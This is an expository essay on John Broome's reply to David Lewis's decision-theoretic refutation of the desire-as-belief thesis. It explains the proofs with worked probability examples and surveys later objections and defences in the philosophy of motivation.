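# Broome's Reply to Lewis on Desire as Belief

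## What is the desire-as-belief thesis, and how did Lewis refute it?

The desire-as-belief thesis is the claim that rational people desire a thing exactly as much as they believe it to be good. The American philosopher David Lewis formulated it in a 1988 article in the journal *Mind*, where he also used decision theory (the mathematical theory of rational belief, desire and choice) to prove it false. The British philosopher and economist John Broome replied in the same journal with a three-page article, *Desire, belief and expectation* (Broome, 1991). He did not dispute the proof but denied that it undermines the position of Lewis's opponents, who can say instead that desire matches expected goodness.

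Those opponents disagree with David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, about what moves people to act. Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief II*, first published in 1996, takes "passions" to cover all desires, including calm ones, and "reason" to mean the faculty that regulates belief. Read this way, Hume held the view now called the Humean theory of motivation, that beliefs never move us to act without some desire. For example, believing that the bus leaves at nine does not move someone to leave the house unless they want to catch it. Anti-Humeans hold that some beliefs, especially beliefs about what is good, can motivate by themselves or necessarily bring desires with them.

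Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief*, a reprint of the 1988 article, has the anti-Humean open with an example. A philosophy department must choose between two job candidates, Meane and Neiss. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is quite the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that appointing Meane would, all things considered, be good. The anti-Humean says that a belief about the good has moved you against your desire.

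Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others cold. You feel enthusiasm at the thought of having Neiss down the corridor. You feel none at the thought of hiring the best available philosopher, but you still want it, and that cold desire moved your hand. This reply stretches "desire" to cover every state that moves us, so the anti-Humean can no longer deny that desires always move us. As Piller (2000) recounts in *Doing What Is Best*, Lewis therefore gives the anti-Humean a different claim to defend: some of the states that move us are themselves beliefs, or, more cautiously, some beliefs necessarily come with matching desires. On this view, you could not believe that Meane's appointment would be good without wanting it. Since belief and desire both come in degrees, the match should also be one of degree, with a person desiring things "just to the extent that he believes they would be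 good".

### Credence and desirability

Because the thesis concerns degrees of belief and desire, Lewis examined it using the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which both attach to propositions. The theory treats a proposition as a set of possible worlds, each a complete way things might be. It describes a rational agent's state of mind with two functions. The credence function P gives her degree of belief in each proposition as a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers obey the rules of probability. The desirability function V gives the strength of her desire that a proposition be true.

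Desirabilities depend on credences, because most propositions could come true in better and worse ways. Let S₁, S₂ and so on be possibilities that exclude one another and between them cover everything that might happen. Jeffrey's formula is then:

V(A) = the sum over i of P(Sᵢ | A) × V(A and Sᵢ)

Here P(Sᵢ | A) is the agent's credence in Sᵢ given A, which equals P(A and Sᵢ) divided by P(A). The desirability of A is thus an average over the ways A could be true, weighted by how likely each way is given A.

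Wolfgang Schwarz uses a picnic to explain these weights in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. The picnic will take place in Alder Park, Buckeye Park or Cedar Park. Suppose your credences in the three are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, and that you desire Alder to degree 0.9 and Buckeye to degree 0.5. Given that the picnic is in Alder or Buckeye, your credence is 0.75 in Alder and 0.25 in Buckeye, so you desire that it be in one of those two parks to degree 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. The weights are conditional credences because plain credences would give 0.32, which is lower than your desire for either park, merely because you think both are unlikely.

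The agent should also learn by conditionalization, which means that on learning E, her new credence in X is her old credence in X given E. If you hear that Cedar Park has shut, your credence in Alder goes from 0.3 to 0.75. Desires also change, but differently. When the agent learns E, the cases where A is true and E is false drop out of the average, so the new desirability of A is the old desirability of "A and E". Lewis's refutation relies on this difference, since the same news can change how much you want A in one way and how strongly you believe any given proposition in another.

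### The thesis

Lewis pairs each proposition A with a second one, written Å and pronounced "A-halo", which is the proposition that A is good. The desire-as-belief thesis is that for every rational agent,

V(A) = P(Å)

According to the thesis, someone who is 70 per cent confident that it would be good for Meane to get the job desires to degree 0.7 that Meane get it. Credences lie between 0 and 1, so the equation makes sense only if desirabilities do too. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, note that one can always rescale desirabilities to fit, provided there is some limit to how much the agent wants or dreads anything. The equation also treats goodness as all or nothing, but this simplification does not affect the proof.

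The anti-Humean needs the equation to hold for every rational agent at all times, because she claims that the belief and the desire *cannot* be separated in a rational mind. For one person at one moment, it might hold by luck or because of a peculiarity of character. Schwarz, in *The deontic logic of Desire as Belief*, imagines an agent whose only basic desire is that the world be as it ought to be, and allows that such an agent's particular credences could satisfy an equation of this kind. To rule out mere coincidence, Lewis includes "necessarily" in the thesis, which says that there is a way of assigning a halo proposition to each A such that, necessarily, the equation holds for any credence distribution. So it must hold both before and after an agent learns something, whatever she learns. If new information could leave a perfectly rational person with a belief of one strength and a desire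 of another, the two would be separable, as Hume thought.

### The proof

Lewis came to think his 1988 proof "needlessly complicated" and offered a shorter one in 1996. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) set it out in two stages in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*.

Suppose the agent learns A itself. What happens to V(A)? By Jeffrey's formula it is an average whose weights are already credences given A, and taking A for granted a second time alters none of them. If the agent also goes on valuing each fully specific situation as she did before, V(A) stays where it was. Her credence in Å, meanwhile, becomes P(Å | A), by conditionalization. The thesis has to hold at both times, so P(Å) equals the old V(A), which equals the new V(A), which equals the new credence in Å. Cutting out the middle:

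P(Å | A) = P(Å)

This says that A and Å are probabilistically independent. Piller paraphrases it as the claim that nothing can be evidence for its own goodness, which is already hard to accept. His counterexample is John, who goes to parties only when he is in a good mood, and whose good moods make parties a success. John's arrival is therefore evidence that it is good that he came.

The second stage shows that learning can make A and Å dependent even if they start out independent, so an anti-Humean can't rescue the thesis by supposing that rational agents keep them independent. Let A be the proposition that Meane gets the job, and suppose you have no idea whether Meane will get it or whether it would be good, and see no link between the two questions. There are four cases, and you give each a credence of 1/4. Your credence in Å is then 1/2, as is your credence in Å given A. Your desire that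 Meane get the job is also 1/2, as the thesis requires. Now a colleague who knows the answers to both questions tells you only "A or Å": either Meane gets the job, or it would be good if Meane did, or both. This rules out the case in which both are false, and you now divide your credence equally among the other three.

| | Before | After learning "A or Å" |
|---|---|---|
| A true, Å true | 1/4 | 1/3 |
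| A true, Å false | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A false, Å true | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A false, Å false | 1/4 | 0 |
| Credence in Å | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Credence in Å given A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Desirability of A | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Your credence in Å has risen to 2/3, because Å is true in two of the three remaining cases. Your credence in Å given A has not changed, because the news ruled out no case in which A is true. V(A) has not changed for the same reason. "A and (A or Å)" is equivalent to A, so every way A could be true is still possible and has the same weight in V(A). You now believe to degree 2/3 that Meane's appointment would be good and desire it to degree 1/2, and you have broken no rule of rationality.

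The four cases are given equal probabilities of 1/4 only for convenience. The argument works whenever all four have positive probability, as Williams (2010) observes in *Counterfactual desire as belief*. It also does not depend on the particular piece of news. In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) have the agent learn instead that A and Å are not both true. With the same starting credences, this lowers P(Å | A) to 0 but P(Å) only to 1/3.

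Hájek and Pettit think it does not help the anti-Humean to say that desire only roughly matches belief in goodness, since the gap between them can be large in either direction. A variation on the table supports this. Suppose you think it very unlikely that Meane will get the job, and give 0.01 to each of the two cases in which A is true and 0.49 to each of the two in which it is false. Credence in Å again starts at 1/2. After you learn "A or Å", it rises to about 0.98, while your desire stays at 1/2.

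An agent could avoid the contradiction only by giving one of the four cases zero credence. Given independence, she would then have to be certain from the outset either about whether A is true or about whether A is good. The thesis is of little interest if it holds only for people with such certainty. Lewis says that, trivial cases aside, it "collapses into contradiction". Philosophers call a proof that a proposed equation holds only in degenerate cases a triviality result.

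Lewis's 1988 proof uses Jeffrey conditionalization, a more general rule for experiences that shift credences without making anything certain. For example, a glimpse in poor light might raise your credence in E from 0.5 to 0.8. Hájek and Pettit explain that under such shifts, the credence in Å changes as a linear function while V(A) changes as a quotient of linear functions, so the two cannot in general stay equal.

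As Piller points out, this means that if the thesis were true, no evidence could change both how likely an agent thinks A is and how much she desires it. Lewis gave a counterexample with characters from *The Pirates of Penzance*. Stanley has escaped the pirates' anger by claiming to be an orphan, and Frederic discovers that Stanley is not one. Frederic now thinks the pirates are more likely to be angry with Stanley, since they are bound to find out. He also thinks Stanley deserves it and, being a moralist, wants them to be angry rather more than he did before. The example is useful because what Frederic learns is less contrived than "A or Å".

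Allowing for degrees of goodness does not rescue the thesis. One can replace Å with a series of propositions, one for each degree to which A might be good, and equate V(A) with the sum of those degrees, each multiplied by the agent's credence that A is good to that degree. Lewis considered this version in 1988 and showed that the same argument applies.

### What the proof assumes

Four assumptions carry the argument.

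1. Desirability is evidential. The weights in Jeffrey's formula measure what A would be evidence for, and not what A would cause. Lewis himself preferred a causal theory for the question of which action to choose. He thought the evidential measure right for a different question, how desirable a state of affairs is, and the thesis concerns that one.

2. Learning that A is true leaves the desirability of A unchanged. Later authors call this Invariance.

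3. Å has a fixed content. For a given A there is one proposition Å, and learning alters only how confident the agent is of it. In Hájek and Pettit's phrase, it is "etched in stone".

4. An agent can learn any proposition of intermediate credence, "A or Å" included, and learn nothing else along with it. Williams separates this from the milder claim that *when* one learns something one should conditionalize on it. The proof of 1988 needs a counterpart, which Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, identify as the assumption that Jeffrey conditionalizing is a rationally permissible way to change one's mind.

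Of these, Lewis argued at most length for Invariance. He reasoned that if the desirability of A changed when the agent learned A, the desirability of at least one maximally specific way for A to be true would also have to change. But a maximally specific case settles everything relevant, including what is good in it, so an agent values it by that standard rather than by her own opinions about goodness. His example was a world in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer excruciating pain for ever. He was willing to value that case highly, on its own terms, while giving it negligible credence.

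### What Lewis concluded

Lewis's proof shows that a set of claims cannot all be true, and he chose to reject the desire-as-belief thesis. Campbell (2017) rejects the proof in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, but still finds it reasonable of Lewis to say that anyone forced to choose between the thesis and Bayesian updating should keep the updating.

Lewis thought the result mattered for ethics too. He wrote in 1996 that if there were propositions that no rational person could believe without a corresponding desire, some of them would presumably be true, and we would want to call the true ones the objective truth about ethical reality. Graham Oddie thinks the proof is unsound, but wrote that a sound version would come as close as any argument could to refuting realism about value, the view that there are facts about what is good. Hájek and Pettit accept the proof but deny that its consequences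 are so far-reaching.

Lewis described his target narrowly. In 1988 he said he would defend Humeanism "against one sort of opponent", and in the sequel he identified another sort he was not attacking. This other anti-Humean holds that all rational agents desire the same thing, namely that the objective good come about. If G is the proposition that the objective good comes about, the claim is that V(A) = P(G | A). Lewis called this view "comparatively simple and unproblematic" and, as Campbell notes, did not try to refute it.

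## What did Broome propose instead?

Campbell observes that Lewis's critics generally accept his proof and argue about how much follows from it, and Broome does the same. Broome thinks neither Humeans nor anti-Humeans need the desire-as-belief thesis that Lewis refuted. He offers both sides instead the desire-as-expectation thesis, that a rational person desires a thing to a degree equal to its expected goodness.

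"Expected" has its statistical sense here. A lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning $50 has an expected prize of $5, although no ticket pays $5. Likewise, the expected goodness of A is an average of how good things might be if A is true, weighted by how likely each possibility is.

### Expected goodness

To state the thesis exactly, sort the possible worlds by how good they are. Let Gᵢ be the proposition that the world as a whole is good to degree i, so that each world falls under exactly one such proposition. The thesis is then:

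V(A) = the sum over i of i × P(Gᵢ | A)

Goodness here belongs to whole worlds, not to A. The agent asks how good the world is likely to be, given that A is true.

An example from Bradley and Stefánsson shows why the degrees matter. You are sailing with two friends, Ann and Bob, when both fall overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good if Ann survived, and just as certain about Bob. You also want both to survive about twice as much as you want Ann alone to survive. If goodness were all or nothing, the desire-as-belief thesis would put your desire for Ann's survival close to 1 and your desire for both to survive close to 2, but no credence can be higher than 1. To keep the thesis, you would have to be no more than about 50 per cent confident that it would be good for Ann to survive. With six friends in the water, the limit for each would be about one in six.

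Broome's thesis is consistent with this case. Suppose the world is good to degree 0 if both friends drown, 5 if one survives and 10 if both do, and that you give Bob a one-in-ten chance of surviving, whether or not Ann does. Your desire that Ann survive is then 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.5, and your desire that both survive is 10. You can be sure that Ann's survival would be good and still want both to survive nearly twice as much.

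The thesis follows from Jeffrey's formula in two steps. The formula works for any way of dividing up the possibilities, so one can divide them by goodness:

V(A) = the sum over i of P(Gᵢ | A) × V(A and Gᵢ)

Every world in which "A and Gᵢ" is true is good to degree i. If the agent also desires each of those worlds to degree i, then any average of those degrees of desire is i, so V(A and Gᵢ) = i. Substituting i for V(A and Gᵢ) in the formula gives Broome's equation. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that the thesis is just a reformulation of Jeffrey's formula, given that the division by goodness exists.

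Whether Broome's thesis follows from decision theory depends on how we read the assumption that the agent desires each world exactly as much as it is good. Bradley and Stefánsson treat the assumption as true by definition, which amounts to sorting the worlds by the agent's own desires. On that reading, nobody who obeys Jeffrey's theory could violate the thesis. On a second reading, facts about the good fix each world's level of goodness, whatever the agent wants. Jeffrey's theory takes an agent's desires about whole worlds as given, so someone who knows that a certain world would be excellent, but does not care whether it is the actual one, obeys the theory and still violates Broome's thesis. On this reading, the thesis is consistent with decision theory but does not follow from it.

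The second reading also constrains attitudes to risk. In an expectation, an even chance of 0 or 10 is worth exactly 5. Many people would rather be sure of saving one friend than toss a coin for both or neither. A defender of the thesis has to say either that these people are irrational or that, on the correct scale, saving both is less than twice as good as saving one.

### Why new information does not break the equation

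The four-case example that refuted Lewis's equation does not refute Broome's. A is again the proposition that Meane gets the job, but G, the proposition that the world is good, replaces Å. If we assume for simplicity that worlds are either good (degree 1) or not (degree 0), Broome's thesis reduces to V(A) = P(G | A), the equation that Lewis called unproblematic. You begin with a credence of 1/4 in each of the four combinations, and your colleague tells you only "A or G".

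| | Before | After learning "A or G" |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in G | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Credence in G given A, and so the desirability of A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Credence in G given not-A, and so the desirability of not-A | 1/2 | 1 |

Your credence in G rises to 2/3, just as your credence in Å did. But this number measures how good you expect the world to be when you take no view on who gets the job, not the desirability of A. Broome's thesis equates the desirability of A with your credence in G given A, and both stay at 1/2. The last row shows that the news still changes what you want. If Meane does not get the job, the world must be good, so you should now hope that Meane does not get it.

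The equation also still holds after the agent learns any other piece of news. Once she learns E, the desirability of A is the old desirability of "A and E". By Broome's thesis, that equals the sum, over every i, of i times her old credence in Gᵢ given "A and E". Those old credences are the same as her new credences in Gᵢ given A, so the two sides remain equal. This reasoning assumes that learning does not change how much she values each world. Bradley and Stefánsson deny that assumption because of where Jeffrey puts the zero point on his scale.

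### The step back to desire as belief

It is tempting to describe P(Gᵢ | A) as the agent's credence that A is good to degree i. Write Åᵢ for the proposition that A is good to degree i. If P(Åᵢ) always equalled P(Gᵢ | A), Broome's equation would become:

V(A) = the sum over i of i × P(Åᵢ)

This is the many-level desire-as-belief thesis, and Lewis's argument also refutes it. If an agent is certain that A's degree of goodness is either 1 or 0, it reduces to the original thesis, V(A) = P(Å₁).

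Bradley and Stefánsson admit that the step looks very plausible, since it is hard to see how your credence that Ann's survival would be good to degree 5 could differ from your credence that the world is good to degree 5, given that she survives. But they report that Broome insists we must not equate the two. The reason is a result that Lewis had already proved about sentences of the form "if A, then C".

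The philosopher Ernest Adams held that people are willing to assert "If A, then C" to the extent that their credence in C given A is high. The simplest explanation would be that the sentence expresses a proposition whose probability always equals P(C | A). In *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, Lewis (1986) extended his earlier proof that no such proposition exists outside trivial cases.

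To see why, suppose there were one, and call it X. If you learned C, your credence in C given A would be 1, so your credence in X would be 1 too. If you learned that C is false, both would be 0. Your present credence in X must be the average of those two values, weighted by how likely you think C is:

P(X) = 1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not-C) = P(C)

But P(X) was supposed to equal P(C | A). So P(C | A) = P(C), and A is no evidence for or against C. Since A and C could be almost any two propositions, almost no proposition could be evidence for another.

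Replacing C with Gᵢ turns this into an argument against Åᵢ. One might object that nobody ever simply learns how good the world is. Lewis conceded that some propositions could not be all the evidence someone receives, and he proved a version of the result for agents who can learn only propositions from a limited list.

Ordinary evidence is enough to cause trouble for Å too. Suppose you will soon hear whether an outside referee's report on Meane is favourable, and you think either result equally likely. Your other credences are as follows.

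| | Favourable report | Unfavourable report |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that Meane gets the job | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Credence that the world is good, given that Meane gets the job | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Your credence that the report was favourable, given that Meane gets the job (A), is 0.8. Your present credence in G given A is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Suppose that a fixed proposition Å always had the same credence as G given A. Your credence in Å would go to 0.9 after a favourable report and to 0.4 after an unfavourable one. These reports are equally likely, so your present credence in Å would have to be 0.65, which contradicts the supposition that it equals your credence in G given A, 0.8.

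The word "fixed" matters because Lewis exempted theories on which "if A, then C" expresses a different proposition for each state of belief. Bradley and Stefánsson rely on a similar variation to defend the many-level thesis.

Williams points out a drawback of Broome's ban on this step. If the only value judgements that need to motivate us are about complete outcomes, Broome's version gives the anti-Humean what she wants. But it is natural to want more, such as an account of how believing that *giving this money to charity is good* could motivate someone. People choose acts, and they rarely have opinions about whole worlds. The anti-Humean's original example also concerned an act, since the belief that moved you was that appointing Meane would be good.

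An anti-Humean could reply by treating "good" as Adams treats "if". Calling an act good would then express a high expectation of good from it, without stating any proposition about the act. This fits the way people talk, but it means that a pattern of credences about how good the world would be moved you to vote, rather than any single belief about Meane's appointment. Williams still thinks Broome's version is useful to the anti-Humean, because it shows that Lewis's framework is not biased against her from the start.

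### What Humeans and anti-Humeans would still dispute

Broome thinks both sides can accept his thesis because it leaves their real disagreement open. In a passage that Bradley and Stefánsson quote, he says they disagree about what ultimately makes a world good. Humeans think that people's desires do, and anti-Humeans deny it. Suppose two worlds differ only in whether the department hires the better philosopher. A Humean who prefers the world where it does will say that this world is better because people want good philosophy, or want something that good philosophy brings. An anti-Humean will say that it is better regardless of what people want, and that people who recognise this come to want it. Both can use the same formula to work out how much to desire Meane's appointment.

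Broome describes the Humean as thinking that goodness depends on "people's desires", while Bradley and Stefánsson speak of the agent's own. If goodness depends only on the agent's own desires, the thesis requires only that she pursue them consistently, which a Humean can easily accept. If it depends on everyone's desires, the thesis requires her to care about what other people want. Hume would have rejected that requirement, since he wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Broome's claim that both sides should accept the thesis is therefore easiest to defend if goodness depends only on the agent's own desires.

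Broome also restates what anti-Humeans believe. According to Bradley and Stefánsson, Lewis's anti-Humean says that the desires that move us are identical with beliefs. Broome's anti-Humean says that we sometimes serve the good as we believe it to be, and that "no desire, other than desires which result from beliefs alone, need enter into it". A desire can result from several beliefs without matching any of them in strength. You might want Meane appointed because you believe that Meane is the better philosopher, that better philosophers make better departments, and that your friendship with Neiss should not count. The anti-Humean can say that these beliefs produced your desire without having to equate the desire with your credence in any one proposition. Hájek and Pettit, by contrast, are content for Lewis to present desire as belief as an anti-Humean thesis.

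A Humean will say that those beliefs produced a desire only because you already wanted the good to come about. This standing desire is central to the position Lewis named "Desire by Necessity", which he set aside in 1996 as unproblematic. He granted that the position is a form of anti-Humeanism, but said that it is "not the right form".

He gave this verdict with hardly any argument, but his 1988 account of the anti-Humean suggests a reason. In that account, a person necessarily has a desire corresponding to each of her beliefs about what would be good. In Desire by Necessity, a rational agent necessarily desires the good itself, and her beliefs only guide her in satisfying that desire, which is the role Hume gave them. The position contradicts Hume's view that reason requires no particular desires, but it does not show that beliefs can move us on their own.

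Broome's equation gives the same numbers whether beliefs about goodness produce desires by themselves or only with the help of a desire for the good that every rational person has. The thesis gives anti-Humeans a consistent account of how strong our desires should be, but they therefore need some other argument to show that beliefs alone produce those desires.

### Later objections

Nissan-Rozen's *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* (2015) treats Broome's thesis and Lewis's Desire by Necessity as the same view. He proves that this view is compatible with three other conditions, which he considers reasonable, only in trivial cases. This is less damaging than Lewis's result was to desire as belief, because the four-case example shows that Broome's equation can still hold after learning in a nontrivial case. A defender can therefore keep the thesis by giving up at least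 one of the other conditions, so the strength of the objection depends on the case for keeping all three.

Another difficulty is that Broome's thesis implies that an agent's desires can conflict with her beliefs about which option is better. In Newcomb's problem, you may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a clear box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected you to take it alone, and has left it empty otherwise. Suppose each $1,000 you receive makes the world better by one unit and nothing else matters. The expected goodness of the world is 990 given that you take only the opaque box and 11 given that you take both, so by Broome's thesis you should much prefer to find yourself taking only the opaque box. Yet you are certain that taking both is better by one unit, whatever the opaque box contains.

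Ahmed and Spencer (2020), in *Objective Value Is Always Newcombizable*, argue that nobody can consistently accept both evidential decision theory and the view that options have objective values. On that view, they argue, you should always be allowed to choose an option you are certain is best, but evidential decision theory sometimes forbids this. Their argument concerns choice, and a defender of Broome can follow Lewis in using the evidential measure only for how desirable a state of affairs is. But an anti-Humean wants beliefs about the good to explain what people do, so she cannot easily set choice aside.

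She could instead adopt a causal version of the thesis, which Bradley and Stefánsson derive from causal decision theory. It replaces P(Gᵢ | A) with the probability that the world *would* be good to degree i if A were true. Your choice cannot change what is in the opaque box, so on this version taking both boxes is more desirable by one unit, which matches your belief about which option is better.

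Broome's formula also requires all degrees of goodness to lie on one scale, which is harder to justify when an agent is unsure what is good. Suppose you are torn between a moral theory on which only total happiness matters and another on which equality matters too. To find the expected goodness of a tax reform, you need to know how a gain according to one theory compares with a loss according to the other. Côté argues in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness* (2023) that, on minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is, the expected moral value of an option is undefined. Nissan-Rozen offers a counterexample in *Against Moral Hedging* (2015) to the view that a morally motivated agent who is uncertain about morality should maximise expected moral value. Both papers are about what to choose, but the desire-as-expectation thesis takes the same kind of average. A defender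 could restrict the thesis to agents who are uncertain only about the facts. That would be a serious loss for the anti-Humean, who is especially interested in how people's desires change when their beliefs about value change.

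## Which steps of Lewis's proof have later authors rejected?

Broome rejects none of the four assumptions behind Lewis's proof and gives up the desire-as-belief thesis. Other authors have tried to save the thesis by denying one of the assumptions or by rewording the thesis so that the proof no longer applies.

### Evidential desirability

In *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, Byrne and Hájek prove a stronger version of Lewis's 1996 result. They then argue that the anti-Humean can escape it by adopting causal decision theory, which values an option by what it would bring about.

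Williams offers some support for Lewis's division between a causal theory of choice and an evidential measure of desirability. Suppose you wake up the day after facing Newcomb's problem and cannot remember what you chose. If you care only about money, you will probably hope that you took only the opaque box, even if taking both was the rational choice. But Williams also finds it odd that it could be rational to bring about not-A when you want A all things considered and A is entirely in your power. Byrne and Hájek object to the division and think causal decision theorists should measure desirability causally too.

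If the anti-Humean uses the causal measure of desirability, the first stage of Lewis's proof fails, because learning A can change how desirable A is. The evidential measure uses credences conditional on A, which stay the same when you learn A. The causal measure uses credences about what would happen if A were true. These depend on what you believe about how things already are, and learning A can change them because A may be evidence about how things already are.

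Newcomb's problem shows how learning what you will do can change an act's causal value without changing its evidential value. Suppose you think you are equally likely to take one box or both, so your credence that the opaque box is full is 1/2. In thousands of dollars, taking both boxes would bring you 1,001 if it is full and 1 if it is empty, so the causal value of taking both is 501. If you then learn that you will take both, your credence that the box is full drops to 0.01, because the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. The causal value of taking both drops to 11, which was already its evidential value before you learned this.

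Williams replies that Lewis's argument works again if we change the update. Instead of conditionalizing on A, the agent adopts the credences she has on the supposition that A were true. Supposing A twice has the same effect as supposing it once, so adopting these credences leaves the causal value of A unchanged. If the new credences also belong to a possible rational agent, the desire-as-belief thesis must hold for her too. It follows that supposing A cannot change one's credence in Å, which is the causal counterpart of Lewis's result that A and Å are independent.

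To derive a contradiction from this, Williams needs a rule for credences under a supposition. He tries in turn several rules that causal decision theorists have proposed.

Under one rule, your credence in X, on the supposition that A, should equal the objective chance you expect X to have given A. If an agent knows all the chances, the chance of Å given A must then equal the chance of Å. The four-case example applies to these chances instead of credences, provided the chances could have been what they would become after conditionalizing on "A or Å".

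Another rule uses dependency hypotheses, which are complete accounts of how the things an agent cares about depend causally on what she does. She works out her credence in X given A under each hypothesis, then averages the results, weighting each by how likely she thinks the hypothesis is. If she is already certain which hypothesis is true, like a player who has looked inside the opaque box, her credences on the supposition of A are her ordinary credences given A, so Lewis's original argument applies to her.

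These agents are unusually well informed, but the thesis applies to every rational agent. An anti-Humean who exempts them must explain why knowing more about chances or causes would weaken the connection between desire and belief about the good.

The desire-as-belief thesis survives under a third rule, imaging, which *Supposition and Choice* presents as the causal theorist's alternative to conditionalization. When you image on A, you move the probability of each world where A is false to the world that would have been actual if A had been true. The anti-Humean can then read Å as "if A were true, things would be good". Supposing A doesn't change your credence in that sentence, because the sentence already contains the supposition, so the required independence always holds.

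Williams thinks imaging is a bad guide to action. Suppose the devil offers you a game in which you flip a fair coin a billion times. If every flip lands heads, you go to hell, and otherwise you get two sweets. If you decline, you get one sweet. The chance of hell is tiny, but hell is bad enough to make playing a terrible idea. Yet some leading theories of counterfactuals, including Lewis's and Williams's own, imply that if you played, the coin would not land heads every time. An agent who images will therefore give hell no weight and play. Williams adds that, in cases described by John Hawthorne, such an agent would play even though the bad outcome was more likely than not.

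A defender of imaging could adopt a different theory of counterfactuals, but Williams expects similar objections to any theory on which imaging departs from expected chance. On a theory where the two agree, his chance version of the proof applies again.

Byrne and Hájek suggest two other replies. The anti-Humean may say that the refutation applies only to "hyper-idealised" rational agents, or that decision theory cannot express her view. But the thesis was meant to describe rational agents, so if it is false of ideal ones, its defender needs some other standard of rationality. Williams thinks both sides lose if decision theory cannot express anti-Humeanism, because anti-Humeans could not use its mathematics to work out what their view implies, and decision theorists could not study how people would decide if the view were true.

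### Fixed content

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but change the thesis. In Lewis's version, each A has a single Å for all rational states of mind. In theirs, which they call Indexical Desire-as-Belief, the Å for a given A can vary from one rational state of mind to another. The two versions differ in the order of "every" and "some", as do "some doctor treats every patient" and "every patient has some doctor". Only the first of these requires one doctor to treat all the patients.

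The change blocks both stages of the proof. In the four-case example, your colleague's news raises your credence in the old Å above your desire for A. But if "A is good" now expresses a different proposition, your desire only has to match your credence in the new one, and it may still do so.

Lewis had foreseen this move and thought it "too easy", because for almost any desire, some proposition has a matching credence. If your desire that Meane be appointed has degree 1/2, it matches your credence that a fair coin will land heads, but nobody would say that "the coin will land heads" means that Meane's appointment would be good. Hájek and Pettit answer that "an easy victory is still a victory". They also point to established ethical theories that give "good" or "right" a shifting content for independent reasons.

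One such view is subjectivism, which holds that "it is good that Meane got the job" means "I approve of Meane's getting the job". Another is James Dreier's speaker-relativism, which holds that the sentence means that the appointment meets certain standards, possibly the speaker's own. Hájek and Pettit say that expressivists, who hold that people use "good" to express approval, are arguably committed to something similar.

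The content of "right" can change with an agent's credences even if the content of "good" does not. Many consequentialists hold that the right option is the one with the highest expected goodness. If the expectation is the agent's own, then "voting for Meane is right for you" is a claim about your credences, and its content changes when they do. Hájek and Pettit think non-consequentialists can say much the same. A person who ought to keep her promises can keep only those she remembers, and she may be unsure which act will keep them.

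These theories show that a shifting content need not be ad hoc, but they do not show that credence in it would match desire. If you know your own credences and can do the sums, you will be certain whether voting for Meane has the highest expected goodness. Your credence that it is right will therefore be 1 or 0, however strongly you want to do it. Subjectivism has the same difficulty, since a person can be certain that she mildly approves of something. The anti-Humean avoids Lewis's contradiction, but she still needs a theory of "good" or "right" that makes the equation true.

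A shifting content also makes disagreement hard to explain. Lewis had raised this problem for similar theories of "if". If you say that Meane's appointment is good and I say that it is not, each of us reports our own approval or disapproval, and both reports may be true. Hájek and Pettit reply that people usually assume that their minds work alike. If our attitudes differ, one of us probably lacks information or has reasoned badly, so we have something to discuss. They think this reply works especially well for "right", where a difference may show only that one of us knows something the other does not. This explains why we would keep talking, but my claim still does not contradict yours.

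### Invariance

Bradley and Stefánsson reject Lewis's assumption that learning A leaves the desirability of A unchanged. They argue that it contradicts the very theory in which Lewis stated his proof. Let T be a tautology, a proposition that is true in every world, such as "Meane gets the job or Meane does not". By Jeffrey's formula:

V(T) = P(A) × V(A) + P(not-A) × V(not-A)

As you become surer of A, the second term shrinks towards zero and V(A) approaches V(T). Once you are certain of A, V(A) equals V(T). Jeffrey also treated V(T) as a constant, by convention zero. So whatever you are certain of has a desirability of zero, however much you wanted it before.

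Rejecting Invariance makes sense if desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that if you are almost certain to survive the day, news that you will survive won't excite you, though news that you won't would devastate you. Rejecting Invariance also makes sense if desirability measures what you would give up to make something true, since you would give up nothing for what you already have. *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* notes that Jeffrey nevertheless accepted a thesis that implies Invariance.

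The argument also seems to threaten Broome's thesis. Suppose you think Meane has an even chance of getting the job. If Meane gets it, the department is equally likely to flourish or merely to cope. The middle two columns of the table give your credences and the goodness of each kind of world before you hear the result. The last column gives the goodness levels after you learn that Meane got the job, with V(T) held at zero.

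| Kind of world | Credence before | Goodness before | Goodness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, department flourishes | 1/4 | 6 | 2 |
| Meane gets the job, department copes | 1/4 | 2 | −2 |
| Meane does not get the job | 1/2 | −4 | ruled out |

Before you learn A, V(A) is 1/2 × 6 + 1/2 × 2 = 4. Afterwards, A is certain, so V(A) is 0 in Jeffrey's theory. But learning A does not change your credences given A, so if the goodness levels stay at 6 and 2, Broome's sum is still 4 and no longer equals V(A).

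Bradley and Stefánsson repair the thesis by letting the worlds' levels of goodness change when the agent gets news. After the news, you subtract 4 from the goodness of each remaining world, and Broome's sum becomes 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × (−2) = 0, as it should. The proposition that the world is good to degree 2 is now true in worlds where the department flourishes, whereas before it was true in worlds where the department copes. In their version of the equation, Gᵢ therefore depends on the agent's current desirabilities. Someone who believes in objective goodness can accept this, because only the zero point has moved, and a flourishing department is still better, by the same amount, than one that copes.

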